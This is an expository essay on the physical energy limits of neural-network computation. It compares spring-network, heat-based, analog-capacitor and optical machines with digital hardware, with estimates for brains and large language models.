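The minimum work for a slow change at constant temperature is the change in free energy, which is calculated by summing exp(−E/kT) over all positions of the objects. For any given h, the sum over the output objects' positions does not depend on where their springs are centred, so the second term contributes only a constant. The hidden layer then contributes a constant for the same reason. The total free energy for D units is −(D/2) kT ln(2πkT/κ), which does not depend on the inputs, weights or offsets. The same steps work for any number of layers, so switching the input slowly from one image to another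 takes no net work, however many weights the network has.

At a finite speed, friction releases heat. If the objects must move by distances Δx in a time τ, the heat is at least the sum of the squared distances divided by μτ, where μ is the speed an object reaches per unit of force. The result comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a distribution from one place to another at the lowest cost. *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022) applies the same theory to erasing a bit in a limited time. Tkachenko also gives a looser bound in terms of noise:

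energy ≥ kT × d × Γ × τ_L/τ.

Here d is the width of the widest layer, Γ measures how clearly the new state stands out from thermal noise, and τ_L is the time a signal takes to spread through the layers.

A network driven faster than it can settle does not produce an answer. He argues that at the fastest usable speed, the settling time grows with Γ and the two cancel, leaving an energy of about kT for each unit in the widest layer. This energy does not depend on the number of weights, because the couplings between the objects do the multiplying. Two adjacent layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them but only 2,000 positions to move.

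The cancellation requires the running time to grow in proportion to Γ, so greater precision still takes either more heat or more time. For example, moving an object on a spring a distance Δ in a time τ releases heat κΔ²τ₀/τ, where κ is the spring's stiffness and τ₀ is the object's settling time. For the object to have 256 distinguishable positions despite thermal noise, κΔ² across its full range must be at least on the order of 65,000 kT. A large move completed in about one settling time therefore releases heat on that scale, and reducing the heat to kT would take some 65,000 settling times. The figure of kT per unit thus applies to a machine that is either imprecise or very slow.

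### The simulation and the figures for large models

Tkachenko tested the scheme in a simulation of a network with 64 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs, which classified images of handwritten digits. He changed the input steadily from one test image to the next, without resetting the network, and varied how long each change took. When the changes were slow, the work was inversely proportional to this time and came within four percent of the optimal-transport bound. When they were very fast, the work was small, but the network had no time to respond and its accuracy dropped to chance.

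He then added thermal noise. Accuracy depended on the ratio of the work to a thermal scale, kT × d × τ_L/τ, and dropped to chance once the ratio fell well below one. Results from seven temperatures and four switching times fell on a single curve. Results from a fifth switching time, equal to τ_L, did not, and he attributes this to changes that were barely complete. The simulation confirms that his equations have the consequences he derived, but it cannot show that anyone could build a material that obeys them.

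He also estimated the energy for large language models, per token (a word or piece of a word), to the nearest order of magnitude:

| Task | Current hardware | Digital minimum from Landauer's bound | Spring network, very slow | Spring network, fastest usable speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model with 65 billion parameters | 1 J | 1e-8 J | 0 | 1e-14 J |
| Training a model with 671 billion parameters | 0.1 J | 1e-8 J | 1e-22 J | 1e-14 J |

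The digital minimum for running the smaller model, which has 65 billion weights, assumes two FLOPs per weight and 16 erased bits per FLOP. That is about 2e12 erasures, or 6e-9 joules. The spring network's figure assumes about a million moving units at roughly kT each, or 4e-15 joules. A million units is too many for a typical layer in a model of this size, so it is best read as the total number of moving units.

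Most of the difference between the two minimums comes from counting units instead of weights. The digital minimum also assumes that the machine erases 16 bits at every FLOP, which a reversible digital computer would not do.

### The cost of learning

Learning dissipates energy even when it is done slowly. To train the spring network, one holds the input at an example and the output at the correct answer. The two usually conflict, which strains the springs. The strain energy is the network's error, and the forces on the weights are the same gradients computed by backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. If the weights can move slowly, they drift in the direction that reduces the strain.

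Presenting the examples takes less energy the more slowly it is done, but learning the weights releases a minimum amount of heat at any speed. Thermal motion blurs each weight by an energy of about half kT, so for the learned weights to stand out, the strain energy must fall by at least about kT per weight, and that energy becomes heat. For 671 billion weights, this comes to 3e-9 joules for the whole of training. Spread over the 1.5e13 tokens of the training data, it gives the 1e-22 joules in the table. A digital computer, by contrast, erases bits again for every example.

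Tkachenko summarizes the energy required as a few kT per parameter, but his simulation suggests that training with so little energy gives poor accuracy. At three times the minimum energy, his fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 24%, compared with 91% at best and 10% for guessing. Coming within one percentage point of the best took about 56,000 times the minimum. If that ratio held for the large model, training would still dissipate only about 2e-4 joules in the weights, though a further factor must be added for examples that pull the weights in different directions. The simulation is weak evidence for the large model, which has 671 billion parameters, because the simulated network had only 1,510.

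His caveats are substantial. The figures leave out the energy for converting data, controlling and measuring the device, correcting errors, and making the dense couplings between layers, which he says dominates today. They also exclude the energy needed to hold the weights in place after training. The scheme does not cover attention, the operation by which language models relate one word to another, so the table extends the result to machines that the derivation does not describe. A physically trained model is also harder to copy than a digital one.

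### A machine that computes with heat

AlMasri (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Cost of Computing with Heat*, finds much harsher limits because he assumes a different machine. His "thermodynamic neuron" is a small group of quantum two-level systems that connects several heat baths. Each input bit sets the temperature of a bath, hot for 0 and cold for 1. Heat flows through the device and brings an output reservoir to a final temperature, which counts as a 1 if it is below a threshold. The device needs no outside control, but the temperature differences that carry the information keep heat flowing.

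Two kinds of noise disturb the output. The first comes from randomness in the heat flow. By a general law of thermodynamics, making such a flow more regular requires producing more entropy, so greater dissipation can reduce this noise. The second comes from fluctuations in the reservoir's temperature, which occur because the reservoir is finite. Greater dissipation does not reduce these fluctuations, so they set a minimum probability of error for the device.

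In AlMasri's example, the reservoir has a heat capacity of 100k, one bath is twice as hot as the other, and the device produces 50k of entropy (equivalent to about 50 kT of heat). The error probability is then at least 2.3%. With unlimited dissipation, his formula still gives a minimum of about 0.04%.

The minimum entropy production rises with depth, because every layer of neurons adds errors. If a whole network may fail at most 1% of the time, each of 10 layers may fail at most 0.1% of the time, and each of 20 layers at most 0.05%, which is close to the error floor. By AlMasri's formula, a chain of 5 neurons must produce an entropy of at least 1,300k, a chain of 10 about 5,400k, and a chain of 20 about 68,000k. A chain of 24 cannot meet the 1% target. Well below the maximum depth, he expects total entropy production to grow roughly in proportion to depth, or as fast as the cube of depth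 if noise grows from layer to layer.

The floor falls extremely quickly as the reservoir grows, and quadrupling the heat capacity in the example lowers it to about 1e-11. It limits how small a heat-based neuron can be, but it implies little about machines that compute with voltages or springs.

Depth has drawbacks in the spring network too. The settling time grows roughly as the square of the number of layers, and each layer passes its noise on through the weights. In Tkachenko's simulated network, the largest amplification between the hidden layer and the output was 3.21, so the output noise in that direction had about 11 times the variance that the output springs alone would produce. The two results differ mainly because the spring network can hold an answer at equilibrium, whereas AlMasri's neurons need a continuous flow of heat.

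Other analog machines use noise to draw random samples from a probability distribution. For these, *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) derives a minimum for the product of energy, time and inaccuracy. Once a machine reaches that minimum, lowering one of the three requires raising at least one of the others.

### What this changes for the brain

In the 2025 version of his paper, Tkachenko estimated upper and lower limits on the brain's rate of information processing. He took the upper limit from Landauer's bound, which allows at most about 3e21 erasures per second at 10 watts. For the lower limit, he assumed 1e11 nerve cells switching 10 times a second, which gives 1e12 bits per second. With Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the lower limit falls to between 1e10 and 1e11. Tkachenko suggested that the true figure lay between 1e15 and 1e19,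 but this range has little support except that it lies between the limits and overlaps with other people's estimates.

The upper limit has a more basic weakness, because it counts erasures, and an analog step need not erase anything. If a synapse's conductance rises and falls with the signal that drives it, Landauer's bound sets no minimum energy for that response. But the synapse's strength persists for a long time, and overwriting it is an erasure. If the strength stores 4.7 bits, each overwriting must release at least 3.3 kT of heat. Even if the brain has 1e15 synapses, the minimum energy for overwriting all of them once is 1.4e-5 joules, less than a millionth of what the brain uses in one second.

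## Why analog precision is expensive

Erasing an 8-bit analog value must release at least 5.5 kT of heat. An ordinary analog circuit uses about 140,000 times as much energy on the same value, because the signal has to stand out from thermal noise and the circuit dissipates the signal's energy after each use.

A capacitor, which can hold a value as a voltage, shows where the figure comes from. A capacitor with capacitance C and voltage v has energy ½Cv². Charge moves randomly in and out through its connection to the rest of the circuit, and in thermal equilibrium this gives the capacitor an average energy of ½kT. Setting the average of ½Cv² equal to ½kT gives a noise voltage whose variance (the average of its square) is kT/C. The resistance of the connection doesn't affect the variance, because a larger resistance makes the voltage fluctuate more slowly but by just as much. At body temperature,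 the typical noise voltage is about 2 millivolts on a 1-femtofarad capacitor and half that on one four times as large.

Now let the voltages from 0 to V represent numbers with b bits of precision. The range divides into 2 to the power b steps. Rounding a voltage to the nearest step gives an error that is equally likely to lie anywhere within half a step either way, and the variance of such an error is one-twelfth of the step squared, or V²/(12 × 4^b). If thermal noise is to add no more error than the rounding does, then

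kT/C ≤ V²/(12 × 4^b), and so CV² ≥ 12 kT × 4^b.

CV² is the energy that a fixed-voltage supply delivers in charging the capacitor over the full range, and a conventional circuit turns all of it into heat by the time it has emptied the capacitor again. (A value in the middle of the range takes half as much.) This minimum, 12 kT × 4^b, is the noise-limited energy of one analog value. At 310 kelvin it comes to:

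| Bits of precision | Distinguishable levels | Noise-limited energy | In joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48 kT | 2.1e-19 |
| 2 | 4 | 192 kT | 8.2e-19 |
| 4 | 16 | about 3,100 kT | 1.3e-17 |
| 5 | 32 | about 12,300 kT | 5.3e-17 |
| 6 | 64 | about 49,000 kT | 2.1e-16 |
| 8 | 256 | about 786,000 kT | 3.4e-15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 12.6 million kT | 5.4e-14 |

Each extra bit requires four times the SNR, and therefore four times the capacitance and energy. Lowering the voltage does not save energy, because an 8-bit value needs 3.4 femtofarads at 1 volt and 340 femtofarads at 0.1 volts, which give the same CV². Averaging does not save energy either, because halving the noise takes four repetitions, each using CV². The same rule applies to an object on a spring, with stiffness replacing C and the distance moved replacing V. This is why 256 distinguishable positions in Tkachenko's spring network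 required energies on the order of 65,000 kT.

The noise-limited energy therefore depends strongly on the precision assumed. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found for the strength of a synapse, it is about 8,100 kT, roughly a hundredth of the 8-bit figure.

### The circuit designers' version

Engineers who design analog-to-digital converters usually write the same limit in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio. Murmann (2012), in *Energy Limits in A/D Converters*, gives it as 8 kT × SNR for each sample and credits the result to papers by Hosticka in 1985 and Vittoz in 1990. The standard test signal is a sine wave that swings over the full range V. Its amplitude is V/2, and its power, measured as the average squared voltage, is V²/8. Dividing by the noise variance kT/C gives

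SNR = CV²/(8 kT), and so CV² = 8 kT × SNR.

Dividing the same signal power, V²/8, by the rounding error of a b-bit value, V²/(12 × 4^b), gives 1.5 × 4^b. Multiplying this ratio by 8 kT gives 12 kT × 4^b, which is the same as the formula in bits.

The factor of 12 depends on a convention about how much noise to tolerate. When the noise variance equals the rounding error variance, the total error variance doubles and the value loses half a bit of its nominal precision. Lundberg's *High-Speed Analog-to-Digital Converter Survey* allows only a quarter as much noise variance, which cuts the loss to about a sixth of a bit but raises the minimum energy to 48 kT × 4^b.

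Real converters follow the fourfold rule only at high precision. Murmann's 2012 survey found that the best high-resolution designs were stuck at about 100 times the limit. He attributed this to their complexity and inefficiency, including amplifiers that add noise and signals that use only part of the supply voltage. At lower resolutions, energy use roughly doubled with each bit. *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann 2021) puts the energy of a b-bit conversion at 100 femtojoules per bit plus 1 attojoule (1e-18 joules) times 4^b. The two terms are equal at about 10 bits. Below that precision, the converter's other circuitry uses more energy than limiting noise does. Even the noise term is about 20 times the physical minimum.

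Differences between transistors also cause errors, since no two are quite identical. Vittoz (1994), in *Analog VLSI Signal Processing*, gives an example in which two transistors of the same design, run at low current with the same voltages, typically differ by about 13% in the current they carry. Larger transistors match better but have more capacitance to charge, and Lundberg reports that overcoming mismatch this way in fast converters takes about 100 times the power needed to overcome thermal noise. However, a designer can measure mismatch and correct for it because it stays fixed, unlike thermal noise, which is different every time.

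### Counting charge carriers

*Brain Efficiency* reaches nearly the same minimum without a capacitor. Cannell treats an analog signal as a number of charge carriers, such as electrons or ions, each of which either crosses a barrier or does not. If N carriers all behaved perfectly, their count could distinguish about N values, or log₂ N bits. But each carrier goes the wrong way with some probability p. For large N, the number of errors follows a bell curve with variance Np(1 − p), and the entropy of that curve is the information lost. Subtracting it gives

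bits = log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe × Np(1 − p)) = ½ log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe × p(1 − p)),

where e is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Cannell takes 70 millivolts, about the voltage of a nerve cell, as the lowest useful voltage, and this gives an error probability of at least 0.06. At that value 2πe × p(1 − p) happens to be almost exactly 1, its logarithm is almost zero, and the formula reduces to

bits ≈ ½ log₂ N, or N ≈ 4^b.

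The random error in a count of N carriers grows as the square root of N, so only about √N different counts can be told apart. Doubling that number takes four times as many carriers, just as it takes four times the capacitance in a capacitor. An 8-bit value needs 65,536 carriers, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts each, they use between 6,600 and 10,000 electronvolts, or 1.0e-15 to 1.6e-15 joules. The capacitor formula gives 21,000 electronvolts, two to three times as much. A capacitor charged to 0.1 volts would need about 210,000 electrons for the same precision, mainly because its charge fluctuates more than the number of Cannell's carriers does.

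The agreement supports the size of the number, but Cannell's formula allows a much lower one, because fewer carriers would be enough if each were more reliable. At 0.25 electronvolts, a carrier goes wrong about once in 12,000 tries, so 256 carriers would nearly always give the right count. They would carry close to 8 bits for about 64 electronvolts, a hundredth of Cannell's figure. Cannell dismisses perfectly reliable carriers as unrealistic and says they would require too much energy in the wiring. That is a fair assumption about ions crossing a membrane at 70 millivolts, but it is still an assumption. A device that counted 256 separate, reliable charges would also be closer to a digital tally than to an analog signal.

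### Where digital arithmetic becomes cheaper

Each extra bit of precision takes much less additional energy in a digital circuit than in an analog one. Going from 8 bits to 9 adds one wire to carry each number and one small adder to the circuit that adds two of them. A multiplier's energy rises faster, roughly as the square of the number of bits, because it forms a one-bit product for every pair of input bits. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 8b² bit erasures to multiply two b-bit numbers, which is 512 for 8 bits. Doubling the precision from 4 bits to 8 multiplies the energy of a digital multiplication by about 4 and the analog energy by 256.

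Sarpeshkar built his 1998 comparison on this difference. In *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems* (2012), he summarizes the result that analog computation uses less energy than digital at low precision and more at high precision. He attributes this to how each machine distributes its information. An analog circuit puts all the bits on one wire and uses a physical law to do the arithmetic in one step, so it needs very few parts, but the noise on that wire must be low enough to distinguish all the bits. A digital circuit needs many more parts, but each only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1.

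The precision at which analog and digital computation use the same energy depends on the energy of the logic gates. The table below compares the noise-limited energy of one analog value with the energy of one digital multiplication that requires 8b² erasures, in units of kT at 310 kelvin. In the third column, each erasure takes the energy of Landauer's bound. In the fourth, it takes 1 electronvolt, Cannell's figure for a reliable bit. In the last, it takes 1,000 times Landauer's bound, the low end of Ray and Crutchfield's range for today's transistor logic.

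| Bits | Analog value | Digital, Landauer's bound | Digital, 1 eV per bit | Digital, 1,000 times the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 22 | 1,200 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 3,100 | 89 | 4,800 | 89,000 |
| 5 | 12,300 | 139 | 7,500 | 139,000 |
| 6 | 49,000 | 200 | 10,800 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 786,000 | 355 | 19,000 | 355,000 |
| 10 | 12.6 million | 555 | 30,000 | 555,000 |

At Landauer's bound, digital multiplication takes less energy than analog at every precision. The analog value takes about nine times as much energy at 1 and 2 bits, where the gap is smallest, and more than 2,000 times as much at 8 bits. Digital still takes less energy if we use Cannell's lower analog figure, about 3.7 kT × 4^b. Analog circuits have an advantage only because real gates use far more energy than the bound. Analog takes less energy up to 9 bits with gates at 10,000 times the bound, up to 7 bits at 1,000 times, and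 up to 4 bits at 1 electronvolt per bit, so the crossover moves to lower precision as gates improve.

These crossovers are rough. They compare one analog value with a whole multiplication, although many multiplications in a weighted sum can share one value. The Landauer column also favors digital machines, which could approach that bound only by recovering nearly all the energy that holds their bits. If the analog machine can also recover its signal energy, the minimum for clearing an 8-bit value is 5.5 kT, far below the 355 kT for the digital multiplication.

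*Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014) works through analog and digital addition on the same hardware, a living yeast cell, representing a number by how many molecules of a protein the cell contains. For analog addition, two genes make the same protein, each at a rate controlled by a different input, and the total amount of protein represents the sum. Because the cell makes and destroys molecules at random times, the count fluctuates, and more precision takes more molecules. For digital addition, b-bit inputs require 17b − 7 different protein signals, or 163 for 10 bits, and Sarpeshkar assumes that each needs 20,000 molecules to register clearly as a 1.

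He estimated that the analog adder used less power than the digital one up to a crossover at nearly 10 bits. At that precision, adding two numbers by either method would take almost all of the cell's power supply. If 2,000 molecules were enough to represent a 1, the crossover would fall to about 7 bits. He expects every technology to have a crossover at a precision that depends on the task, and analog keeps its advantage to higher precision on tasks that need fewer analog parts.

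Sarpeshkar also proposes avoiding the fourfold rule with a method from digital design. Several analog units of moderate precision each handle part of a number and pass carries between them, as columns do in ordinary addition. His group built a chip that adds 16-bit numbers with four 4-bit analog units. The noise-limited energy of a single 16-bit value is about 5e10 kT. Four 4-bit values take about 12,000 kT in total, roughly four million times less, plus whatever the carries use. He thinks cells compute with many interacting units of 2 to 5 bits, and that neurons use parts of similarly modest precision to save energy.

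In silicon, too, the energy of analog computation rises steeply with precision. In an analog array for neural networks that Murmann modelled in 2021, a MAC takes 3.8 femtojoules at 4 bits, including its share of the converter, and more than 200 beyond 8 bits. The best digital designs used about 150 to 200 femtojoules per 8-bit MAC, mostly to read and write small memories next to the arithmetic circuits. Murmann concluded that analog hardware would struggle to compete with digital above 6 or 7 bits, and Cannell puts the crossover near 8. Both estimates reflect current engineering more than physical limits, since Murmann's modelled energy at 4 bits is still nearly 300 times the noise-limited value.

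Murmann notes that trained networks can run on 4 bits or fewer, particularly if noise was part of their training, while training itself tends to need at least 8-bit floating-point numbers. Analog hardware is therefore better suited to running a network than to training one. Vittoz made the same case for machine perception in 1994, asking "why would 16-bit data be needed to recognize a human face?" A cochlear implant processor built by Sarpeshkar's group supports his argument. Sarpeshkar reports that it analysed sound with analog circuits and used a twentieth of the power of a conventional design that digitized the sound first.

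### Recovering the signal energy

Thermal noise sets a minimum on the energy needed to store a single voltage at a given precision, but no physical law requires the circuit to turn that energy into heat. The derivation gives a minimum for heat only because it assumes that a fixed supply charges the capacitor and a switch then discharges it to ground.

A supply that ramps slowly avoids most of the loss, as it does for digital nodes. The loss is again CV² multiplied by RC/T for a ramp of duration T. For an 8-bit value on a 3.4-femtofarad capacitor behind a 10-kilohm switch, RC is 34 picoseconds. A ramp a thousand times as long, 34 nanoseconds, loses about 790 kT, a thousandth of the noise-limited energy.

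Recovering the charge is harder for an analog value than for a bit. Every digital node that holds a 1 has the same voltage, so one supply can serve them all. An analog node can have any voltage in its range, and connecting it to a supply that differs by ΔV wastes ½C(ΔV)² of energy. For an 8-bit value, a mismatch of a quarter of the range would lose about 25,000 kT. If the supply matched the stored voltage to within a single step, the loss would be only 6 kT, whatever the precision. The recovery circuit therefore needs a source that can reproduce the value almost as accurately as the capacitor holds it. The source that set the value is the obvious candidate, provided that it still has its own inputs and can ramp back down while connected. Reversible logic also requires digital machines to keep their inputs.

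Designers have begun to recycle energy. Murmann ended his 2012 slides by asking whether converters could recycle the signal charge, and he described one that drove its clock with a resonant circuit and used 54% less energy than CV². Sarpeshkar describes an implant that recycles energy while stimulating nerves, which cuts the heat by a factor of at least two to three. Both savings are far smaller than a thousandfold reduction.

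The noise-limited energy is the minimum for conventional irreversible hardware, and practical designs use much more. An analog machine that recovered its signal energy could use less without violating the laws of physics. Any argument that uses 3.4 femtojoules per 8-bit operation to rule out an estimate of the brain's computing power therefore assumes that the brain's signals have 8 bits of precision and that the brain discards their energy after each use.

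## How a weighted sum shares its energy

The noise-limited energy of an 8-bit value, 786,000 kT, applies to a voltage that a circuit reads individually. A neural network uses only the total of hundreds or thousands of products, so only the total has to be precise. Each MAC can be very noisy and use much less energy. How much less depends on whether the products mostly reinforce one another or mostly cancel.

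### Ten thousand capacitors on one wire

Suppose N capacitors, each with capacitance C, hold one product each as a voltage, and a switch then connects them all to one wire. Charge flows between them until they share the same voltage, which is the average of the N products. Together they behave like a single capacitor with capacitance NC, so the noise voltage on the wire has a variance of kT/(NC).

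If the products add in step, meaning that they rise and fall together, their average can swing over the full range V however many there are. Then

SNR = V² ÷ kT/(NC) = NCV²/kT.

The rule for a single capacitor, CV² ≥ 12 kT × 4^b, applies to all N capacitors together, so the energy per MAC is 12 kT × 4^b divided by N. For an 8-bit output and a fan-in of 10,000, that is about 79 kT. The whole sum takes 786,000 kT, the same as storing one 8-bit value on a single capacitor. At 79 kT, each capacitor stores its product with only about 1.4 bits of precision, but the errors of the 10,000 capacitors are independent and mostly average out.

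Now suppose each voltage is +V or −V at random. About half the products cancel the other half, and the average is typically only V/√N, or V/100 for 10,000 inputs. The signal power is V²/N, and so

SNR = V²/N ÷ kT/(NC) = CV²/kT.

The energy per MAC does not depend on N, the number of terms in the sum. An SNR of 10 takes 10 kT per MAC, and the only way to use less is to accept a lower SNR.

Both calculations have the same capacitors and noise, but they differ in how much of the wire's range the answer uses. At 79 kT per MAC and a fan-in of 10,000, the noise is about 0.1% of V. An output that swings over the whole range has 8 bits of precision, but a random sum is typically 1% of V, which gives an SNR of 79. *Machine Intelligence on Wireless Edge Networks* (Vadlamani, Sulimany et al., 2025) converts an SNR into bits with the formula ½ log₂(1 + SNR), which gives the random sum about 3 bits. An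 SNR of 10 gives 1.7 bits.

The table gives the energy per MAC in units of kT. For random signs, the bits of precision are relative to the output's typical size, not the full range.

| Bits at the output | In step, N = 100 | In step, N = 10,000 | Random signs, any N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 4 | 31 | 0.3 | 255 |
| 6 | 490 | 4.9 | 4,100 |
| 8 | 7,900 | 79 | 65,500 |

The entries below kT do not conflict with Landauer's bound, because a capacitor charged that weakly holds much less than one bit.

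Vadlamani and colleagues simulated the random case. In their scheme, a base station broadcasts a network's weights as radio waves, and the mixer in a phone's receiver multiplies them by the phone's own data. The test vectors had 256 random entries of either sign. Precision rose with signal power up to a peak, then fell because the mixer no longer multiplied accurately. The energies they plot include both radio signals but leave out the converter that reads the result.

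### Which case a real sum resembles

When the products in a weighted sum all have the same sign, the useful part of the sum may still grow only as √N, as it does with random signs. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) considers a sum of 256 products, each of which is 1 with probability one quarter and otherwise 0. The sum can be anything from 0 to 256, but it averages 64 and typically differs from that by about 7. The average is the same for every input, so only the deviation from it carries information, and that deviation grows as √N.

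Kavishwar and Shanbhag judged their simulated chip by the error in the final sum. Setting the converter's levels to suit the values that occur let the converter use 3 fewer bits than earlier methods required, with four times the signal-to-noise ratio.

For fan-in to save energy, the part of the sum that varies from input to input must add in step. This happens when the weights match a pattern that is sometimes present in the inputs. In a large sum, the match need not be close. If 50.5% of 10,000 products are positive and 49.5% negative, the average is V/100, about what random signs would typically give. With a split of 55% to 45%, the average is ten times larger, which raises the SNR a hundredfold for the same energy. The higher SNR is useful as long as the agreement between inputs and weights is what the network needs to detect.

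*Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) analyses a network of this kind, a memory that recalls stored patterns. It calculates that total energy grows in proportion to the number of neurons, although the number of connections grows much faster. The calculation limits the voltages and fixes the total conductance of each wire, so each connection's share shrinks as more connections join the wire. If the products had random signs, the voltage on the wire would also shrink as connections were added, while the thermal noise stayed the same. The energy saving suits a memory better than it suits arbitrary sums, because the products of a matching pattern add up instead of cancelling.

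### Sums of light

Researchers have come closest to these limits with light. A photon of green light carries about 90 kT, so thermal motion hardly disturbs it. The main noise is shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons. When n photons are expected, a detector will typically count between n − √n and n + √n, which gives an SNR of n. If each of N products contributes n photons and all of them add, the SNR is N × n. The photons needed per MAC for a given precision then fall as 1/N, as the energy does for capacitors in step.

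Subtraction removes this advantage. An optical machine can compute a signed sum by counting the light from the positive and negative products separately, then subtracting. This cancels signal without cancelling the fluctuations. *LIELLA* (2026) models the noise in networks that receive their weights as light, and in its model the shot noise of a sum depends on the magnitudes of the weights regardless of sign. With random signs, the SNR is roughly n, the number of photons per MAC, whatever the fan-in.

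Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, proposed a way to multiply signed numbers with light. Two pulses, whose amplitudes represent an input x and a weight w, meet at a half-reflecting mirror. One outgoing beam has an amplitude proportional to x + w and the other to x − w. Detectors respond to the square of the amplitude, so the difference between their readings is proportional to (x + w)² − (x − w)² = 4xw. Pulses for each further input and weight follow, and the detectors add up the charge.

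In simulations of networks that classify handwritten digits, a network with inner layers of 100 units needed 5 to 10 photons per multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) to stay near its normal accuracy despite shot noise. A network with inner layers of 1,000 units needed 0.5 to 1 photons per MAC, or 5e-20 to 1e-19 joules. One network with eight times as many MACs as another was more accurate for any given total number of photons, so the number of operations was a poor guide to the energy needed.

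The tenfold saving from a tenfold increase in width looks like the in-step case. By Hamerly and colleagues' noise formula, a sum of 1,000 products at one photon each has an SNR of about 1,000 if the products are in step and about 1 if their signs are random. But the saving could also arise because the next layer of a wider network averages over more units and can tolerate noisier ones. The simulation does not distinguish between these explanations.

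They also compared their figure with the Landauer minimum for a digital 32-bit MAC, about 3e-18 joules, which is 30 to 60 times as large. The gap is this large because the digital machine uses far more precision than the task requires. At 8b² erasures per multiplication, the digital minimum is about 4e-19 joules for 4-bit numbers, four to eight times the optical figure. For 2-bit numbers it is about 1e-19 joules, no higher than the top of the optical range. A digital machine that avoided erasing its intermediate results could go lower still. The optical advantage also vanished on a harder task, image classification with AlexNet, which needed about 20 photons per MAC, or 3e-18 joules, mainly because the sums in its first layer have only 363 terms.

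The optical figures count only the light entering an ideal device. Hamerly and colleagues expected the electronics of a near-term machine to use a few picojoules (1e-12 joules) per neuron. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, that is a few femtojoules per MAC, tens of thousands of times the energy of the light. Generating the weight pulses would take at least another femtojoule per MAC unless many copies of the network shared the same pulses.

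### Experiments with less than one photon per multiplication

*An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with a phone screen. Each pixel's brightness represented an input, and the transparency of a matching pixel on a second panel represented a weight. A lens focused the light from up to 505,521 pairs of pixels onto one detector.

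For sums of that size, made from pairs of photographs, 0.001 detected photons per multiplication gave an error of about 6%, equivalent to 4 bits. About 500 photons reached the detector for the entire sum. That is less than a tenth of kT per MAC, which is possible because brightness and transparency cannot be negative, so every product adds to the total. With 2 or more photons per multiplication, the error stopped falling at about 0.2%, probably because of stray light between neighbouring pixels and imperfect focusing.

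Wang and colleagues then ran a trained network on the first 130 images of a standard set of handwritten digits. It classified about 90% correctly with 0.66 photons per multiplication and about 99% with 3.1, matching the same network on a digital computer. This took hundreds of times more light per multiplication than the photographs did. The sums were much shorter, with at most 784 terms. The weights also had both signs, so they shifted them all to positive values, which added light that brought noise but no signal, and subtracted a correction afterwards.

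Reaching 99% took about 2.3e-13 joules of light per image, including the light that the second panel absorbed. This excludes the electronics, and the apparatus was not meant to save electricity. Wang and colleagues expected light to account for about 1% of the energy of a complete system. In the preprint, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021) had sketched a machine that multiplies by a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. It would detect about 1e-18 joules of light per MAC but use about 1e-15 joules per MAC in total. Larger matrices would spread most of the total energy over more MACs, but powering the pixels would still take about 6e-17 joules per MAC because each weight needs its own pixel.

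Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, asked whether language models benefit in the same way. They ran sample sums from a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a similar apparatus. They checked a simulator against the measured errors, then used it to simulate models 192 to 1,536 units wide with shot noise added. As width increased, the number of photons per sum needed to match an 8-bit digital model stayed roughly constant, so the number per MAC fell almost in inverse proportion to width.

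That is the in-step rule, although a Transformer's weights have both signs. Anderson and colleagues found that their largest model needed even fewer photons per sum, and suggested that larger Transformers may need less precise outputs. If so, part of the saving comes from tolerating noise rather than from fan-in. Their measured trend also covers only an eightfold range of widths.

Their energy estimate includes the electronics, unlike the figures for the digit experiments, and most of the energy goes to loading and detecting the data. They estimated that optics would use 140 times less energy than an Nvidia A100, the leading graphics chip at the time, for a model with 530 billion parameters. The estimate assumes a machine that holds millions of weights in place and multiplies by them every tenth of a nanosecond. They called it an open challenge to build a machine that is fast, large and efficient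 at once.

The experiment that used the least light among these treated noise as part of the computation. In *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used detectors that click when at least one photon arrives. Each detector was a hidden unit of the network and output 1 or 0. With about one photon per unit, the SNR was about 1, and repeating the same input often gave a different pattern of clicks. Because ordinary training cannot cope with that much noise, Ma and colleagues simulated the random clicks during training and used the probability of a click to calculate how to adjust the weights.

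With 400 hidden units and five repetitions per image, the network classified 98% of 100 test digits correctly using an average of 0.038 photons per MAC, which is 1.4e-20 joules or about 3 kT. The final layer, which needed a high SNR, used most of the photons. In a version that computed the final layer digitally, the hidden layer used about 0.0008 photons per MAC.

Ma and colleagues' experiment combines both ways of saving energy. The hidden layer's weights were all positive, so the light added up without cancelling, and the network tolerated an SNR near 1. With random signs, the same SNR would take about one photon per MAC. In their simulations, deeper networks with signed weights were almost as accurate on small colour photographs as ordinary networks of similar size, but they have not built one. Their measurements include only detected light, not the electronics, and they say it is unclear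 how much a whole system would gain from using one photon per neuron instead of a few hundred.

Two papers describe systems that use even less light by measuring less. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) reports accurate classification by an optical system that detects only a few photons per image. *Quantum Optical Neuron for Image Classification via Multiphoton Interference* (2026) computes with pairs of photons that meet at a half-reflecting mirror. The chance that the two photons leave on different sides depends on how closely their shapes match, and that match serves as the weighted sum. The paper calculates that the number of pairs needed depends only on the desired precision, not on the number of pixels.

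That result assumes the required precision stays the same as the image grows. For two unrelated patterns of N pixels, the normalized overlap is about 1/√N, and the chance that the two photons leave on different sides depends on the square of this overlap, about 1/N. Detecting a difference that small would take on the order of N² photon pairs, so the number of pairs stays constant only if the pattern and the weights match well.

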